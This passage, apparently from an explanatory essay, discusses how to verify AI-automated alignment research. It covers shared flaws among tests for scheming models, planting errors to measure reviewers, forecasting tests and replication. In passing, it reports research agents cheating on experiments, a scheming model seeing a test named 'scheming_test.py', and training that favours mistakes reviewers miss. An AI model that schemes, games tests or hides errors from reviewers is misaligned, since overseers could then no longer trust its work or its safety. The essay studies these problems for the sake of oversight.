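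Some invented numbers show how much a flaw shared by all ten experiments could matter. Suppose that, before any research, the model has a 50 percent chance of scheming. A safe model passes every experiment, and a scheming model has a one in three chance of passing each. If the experiments are independent, a model that passes all ten has only about a 1 in 59,000 chance of scheming. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten share a flaw that lets any scheming model pass, a scheming model has about a 10 percent chance of passing them all. The probability that a model with ten passes is scheming is then 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 9 percent. A hundred more experiments with the same possible flaw would leave it at about 9 percent.

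Bowkis and colleagues also expect the errors in AI-generated research to be unusually hard to find. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In the formula above, *f* would rise as training continued, and an estimate based on an earlier model's mistakes would be too low. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name.

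Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them, as they did with the idea that light travels through an invisible ether. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research may not get that chance, since the mistake could come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model. Carlsmith similarly argues that a bug in research on making AI more capable may ruin a training run, after which the researchers can try again, but a flaw in the argument that a model is safe may do much more harm.

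Carlsmith accepts that any argument for a model's safety is partly conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can take on well-defined experimental tasks. They disagree about how much success on work that people can check should raise confidence in work that they can't. Neither of the 2026 experiments with Claude agents settles this disagreement, because both used problems whose solutions could be scored. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

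Bowkis and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about combining evidence, because extra experiments cannot remove an error that they all share. This is a reason to seek more varied evidence rather than to leave the experiments to people, whose work can also share assumptions. Good early results could also lead people to rely fully on automated research too soon. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent and leave little margin for error.

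### Planting known errors

Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. suggest testing reviewers by planting errors in the research they check. Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a batch of machine-written papers, and the reviewers find 18 of them along with nine real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have caught about 90 percent of the real errors, and about one remains. This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. A true catch rate of 72 percent could also produce 18 finds, and three or four real errors would then remain.

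The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. They may well be easier, because a person had to think of them. If Wen and colleagues had planted examples of cheating before their experiment, they would have left out the tricks their agents used, because none of them had predicted those tricks. Asking another AI system to hide the errors could produce a wider variety. Planting correct but surprising results as well would show whether the reviewers catch errors simply by rejecting most of what they see.

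Correct answers can serve the same purpose if the people or systems under test don't know them. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. Like people supervising a more capable AI, these physicists can't easily judge the work themselves, but specialists can grade the answers and so test the method of supervision. The results will be less reassuring for questions on which even specialists disagree.

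### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims that nobody can check today will become checkable later. Protein structure contests rely on this, and Carlsmith proposes a similar test for forecasting that uses events from after a model's training data ended. An advantage of forecasts is that even the person setting the test doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

Questions that resolve within a few months may be poor preparation for ones that take decades. By the time these longer questions resolve, developers may have replaced the system that made the predictions. For the most serious safety claims, the outcome that disproves the prediction could be the disaster it was supposed to rule out.

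By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 independent trials without one. Companies release only a few major models a year, far too few if each model counts as one trial. A single model may have millions of harmless conversations, but these are not millions of independent trials if the worry is that it would behave differently in a situation that none of them included.

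### Repeating the work elsewhere

Automated AI research is easier to rerun than chemistry. Each of Chen and colleagues' methods trained in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so an outside group could retrain 60 randomly chosen methods in about 30 processor-hours. If all 60 gave the reported result, the share of results that fail to reproduce would probably be below 5 percent.

That audit would catch invented numbers and lucky scores, but not a method that exploits a quirk in the test data, because the quirk would still be there. To catch that, the second group would need its own tests and its own code. If it used AI agents, it should also use a different model from the one that did the original work. Even models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and may make some of the same mistakes.

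The more a repeat experiment differs from the original, the harder a failure is to interpret. When Wen and colleagues applied their agents' method to Claude Sonnet 4, they changed the model, the data and the training software together, and the gain disappeared. They suspect their way of extracting the larger model's preferences was too crude, but they also note that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents started with. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to change one thing at a time.
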